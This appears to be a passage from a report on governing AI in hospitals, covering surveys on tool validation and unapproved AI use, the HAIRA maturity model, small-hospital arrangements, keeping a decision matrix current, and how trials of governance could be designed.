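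The 2026 surveys are much smaller. For one of them, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, and the research firm KLAS interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organisations that had deployed outside vendors' AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, but only 44% of leaders reported a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, and others meant tracking accuracy and bias over time, so the 92% covers very different amounts of work.

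In *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, a survey by the commercial pollster Black Book Research, only 22% of 182 hospital leaders were highly confident that they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of an AI output within 30 days. A third said that unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance staff was slowing them down. A hospital can test how well it can explain an output by picking one from last month and asking for the model version, the decision and the name of the person who made the decision.

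### Tools that nobody approved

Staff also use AI tools that are not on any list. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a December 2025 survey for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools to hospitals. Forty per cent of respondents had encountered an unauthorised tool at work, 17% had used one, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. The headline's 57% is the sum of the 40% and the 17%, which is correct only if no one is in both groups. The online sample had 256 care providers and 262 administrators (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

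Surveys of organisations give higher figures. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) covers a report by Imprivata, which sells access-control software. The 72% is compatible with the 17% because an organisation is counted even if only a few of its people use an unapproved tool.

Even careful review covers only the tools that staff submit. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) reports on a survey by Paubox, a security vendor, about software that staff build with AI coding assistants. Nearly nine in ten healthcare leaders said that security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed such code before it handled patient data, yet seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security.

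An official audit in Ontario gives figures for the public service, but not for hospitals. Government staff visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) classed 244 of them as unsafe and unsecured, using scores from a Microsoft security tool. This counts websites rather than visits, so it doesn't show how much staff used the unsafe ones. Staff made little use of the approved chatbot, Microsoft Copilot Chat, compared with unapproved tools. The responsible ministry had no controls to stop staff from accidentally uploading personal information, according to CP24 (2026).

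The low use of Copilot suggests that providing an approved tool isn't enough. A hospital also has to find out what the unapproved one does better. Suppose a nurse uses a public chatbot to rewrite discharge instructions in simple language. The constructed matrix could have a row for this:

- Anyone who finds an unapproved tool tells the chief information officer's team within a day.
- The team blocks the tool immediately if it receives patient data.
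- Within ten working days, the chief information officer either bans the use or sends it for grading and approval.
- Staff who report their own use before anyone is harmed face no discipline.

The last rule may seem lenient, but managers will hear about few of these tools if reporting one puts a nurse's job at risk.

### What maturity models measure

A maturity model places an organisation on a ladder according to how developed its procedures are. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed published governance frameworks and built one called HAIRA, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment. It has seven domains:

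- organisational structure
- defining the problem
- evaluating outside products
- developing algorithms
- validating models locally
- deployment
- monitoring

Each domain has minimum standards for five levels. At level 1, existing leaders decide AI questions as they arise and rely on vendors' claims. Level 2 adds a basic oversight committee and regular performance reviews, and Hussein and colleagues call it the ideal minimum for any system that has deployed AI. Level 3, the target for community and regional systems, requires a named governance body with decision rights, documented local validation that includes checks on patient subgroups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. Levels 4 and 5 are for large academic centres that develop their own AI.

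In HAIRA, a hospital's weakest domain sets its overall level. A hospital at level 4 in six domains and level 2 in monitoring would average 3.7, but its overall level would be 2. This is sensible, because even an excellent committee can't act on a tool's failure if nobody reports it. A hospital can also score its departments separately. Radiology might be at level 4 in a hospital that is at level 2 overall.

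Like the Joint Commission's certification, HAIRA measures whether governance arrangements exist. Hospitals score themselves on HAIRA. The hypothetical hospital could have a named body with decision rights and still find that 45% of its bed promises don't follow the matrix, so it should report its audit results alongside its HAIRA level.

Surveys also define "mature" differently. In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) and a market research firm, 18% had a mature AI programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. HFMA defined this as a later-stage governance structure and an evolving or complete AI strategy. A system could meet that definition and still fail HAIRA's level 3 because it had no live monitoring. The share of systems with any AI governance process rose from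 41% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, which is probably too large a change to be explained by a difference in definitions.

### What a small hospital can drop or share

Small hospitals are less likely to use AI, but many do. In the national survey, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest. It was also less common in independent hospitals (37%) than in members of multi-hospital systems (86%). In the Black Book survey, only 15% of leaders at the smallest organisations were highly confident that they could produce an audit trail.

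Watts and colleagues hold that every hospital has to govern its AI, but that a community hospital in northern Ontario can build the same components on a smaller scale than an urban teaching hospital. For a hypothetical 40-bed hospital with three AI tools, this could mean:

| Drop | Share with other hospitals | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A separate AI committee, if an existing management meeting can do its work | Validation, contract review and training materials | A named person on every shift who makes each case decision |
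| Numerical risk scores, if three tools are easy to rank by discussion | Monthly monitoring of each tool's performance | Someone in the building who can stop a tool at night |
| Rows for tools it doesn't have | Auditors, who trace each other's decisions | A fallback that its own staff have practised |

Hospitals can share tasks that are the same everywhere or that need an expert for a few days a year, but not decisions that depend on seeing the patient, or stopping a tool on a ward when the phone line to the regional centre is down. Healthcare Innovation reports that more than 100 organisations, including community health centres, helped develop the CHAI governance playbooks, so a small hospital can start from those.

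In a small hospital that promises only 60 beds a month, an auditor can trace every promise in 15 hours, so the result for that month has no sampling error. An independent audit is harder to arrange, because the person who approved the tool may also run it and be the only one free to audit it. Two neighbouring hospitals could solve this by exchanging auditors for two days a year.

### Changing the table

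*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends version control and documented approval for model updates, and changes to the matrix need both too. One named owner, such as the board secretary, keeps the current version and a log of what changed, why, and who approved it. The owner doesn't decide who has authority, and only the board can change a row it approved.

Each row should have its own review date, at most a year away. Some events should force an earlier revision:

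| Constructed event | What the owner does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A role in the table becomes vacant | Gets a substitute approved for every row that names the role | Before the person's last shift |
| Staff fail a drill | Sends the row back to its approver | Ten working days |
| Fewer than 80% of audited decisions match a row | Asks whether the practice or the table should change | One month |
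| A new law will assign a decision | Has a lawyer check the affected rows | Three months before it takes effect |
| A tool gets a new grade | Updates its approver and reports | Before the changed tool goes live |

A new version of the matrix is useless if staff don't know about it, and many don't know their hospital's existing rules. TechTarget's *Survey* describes an Ipsos poll of 355 American doctors and nurses in March 2026, published by Wolters Kluwer Health. Only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those, 22% (about 6% of everyone polled) knew of rules dividing responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools. Some of the others may work at hospitals that have such rules but haven't explained them well.

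Voluntary training is unlikely to fix this. In the Ontario public service, only 3% of staff (1,800 of 55,000) had completed the optional course on responsible AI by August 2025. A hospital could instead brief staff only on the matrix rows they use, at the start of a shift and in paid time. If the authority to stop the example alert changes, the ward manager explains the change at each handover for a week and updates the card kept by the phone. The owner then asks ten night nurses who can stop the alert that night. If fewer than eight know, the manager repeats the briefing. If a change is urgent, the site manager rings each ward.

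### Whether any of this helps patients

There is little evidence that AI governance improves patients' outcomes. Hussein and colleagues write that hospitals have adopted many governance frameworks too recently for extensive testing, so it is hard to tell whether they reduce risk. They recommend randomised trials.

An observational study would be quicker. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses the 2024 national survey to count how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital performs on most or all of its predictive AI. Researchers could link that count to patients' outcomes. But hospitals that check their models carefully tend to be larger and may have more nurses and newer equipment. Adjusting for size and finances would remove only part of these differences.

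A trial could randomise hospitals that already use the same deterioration alert. Half would adopt a matrix with drills and audits, and half would keep their existing rules. Randomising wards within one hospital would be cheaper, but doctors cover several wards at night and would bring the new rules to wards meant to keep the old ones.

The choice of outcome largely determines the size of the trial. Suppose nurses examine 60% of patients within 15 minutes of a high score, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. They would need about 350 alerts per group if every alert were independent, but alerts from the same hospital resemble each other. With 50 alerts per hospital and an intraclass correlation (a measure of that resemblance) of 0.05, they would need about 1,220 alerts, or 25 hospitals, per group.

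An effect on deaths would be much harder to detect. Detecting a fall in mortality from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital. A first trial should therefore measure response times and unplanned transfers to intensive care. It should also count the extra hours nurses spend on examinations, because faster responses to the alert could leave other patients waiting.

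The researchers should take response times from the paging system and door or bedside log-ins, not from the forms that the matrix introduces. Otherwise, hospitals with the matrix could appear to respond faster simply because their staff had become better at filling them in.
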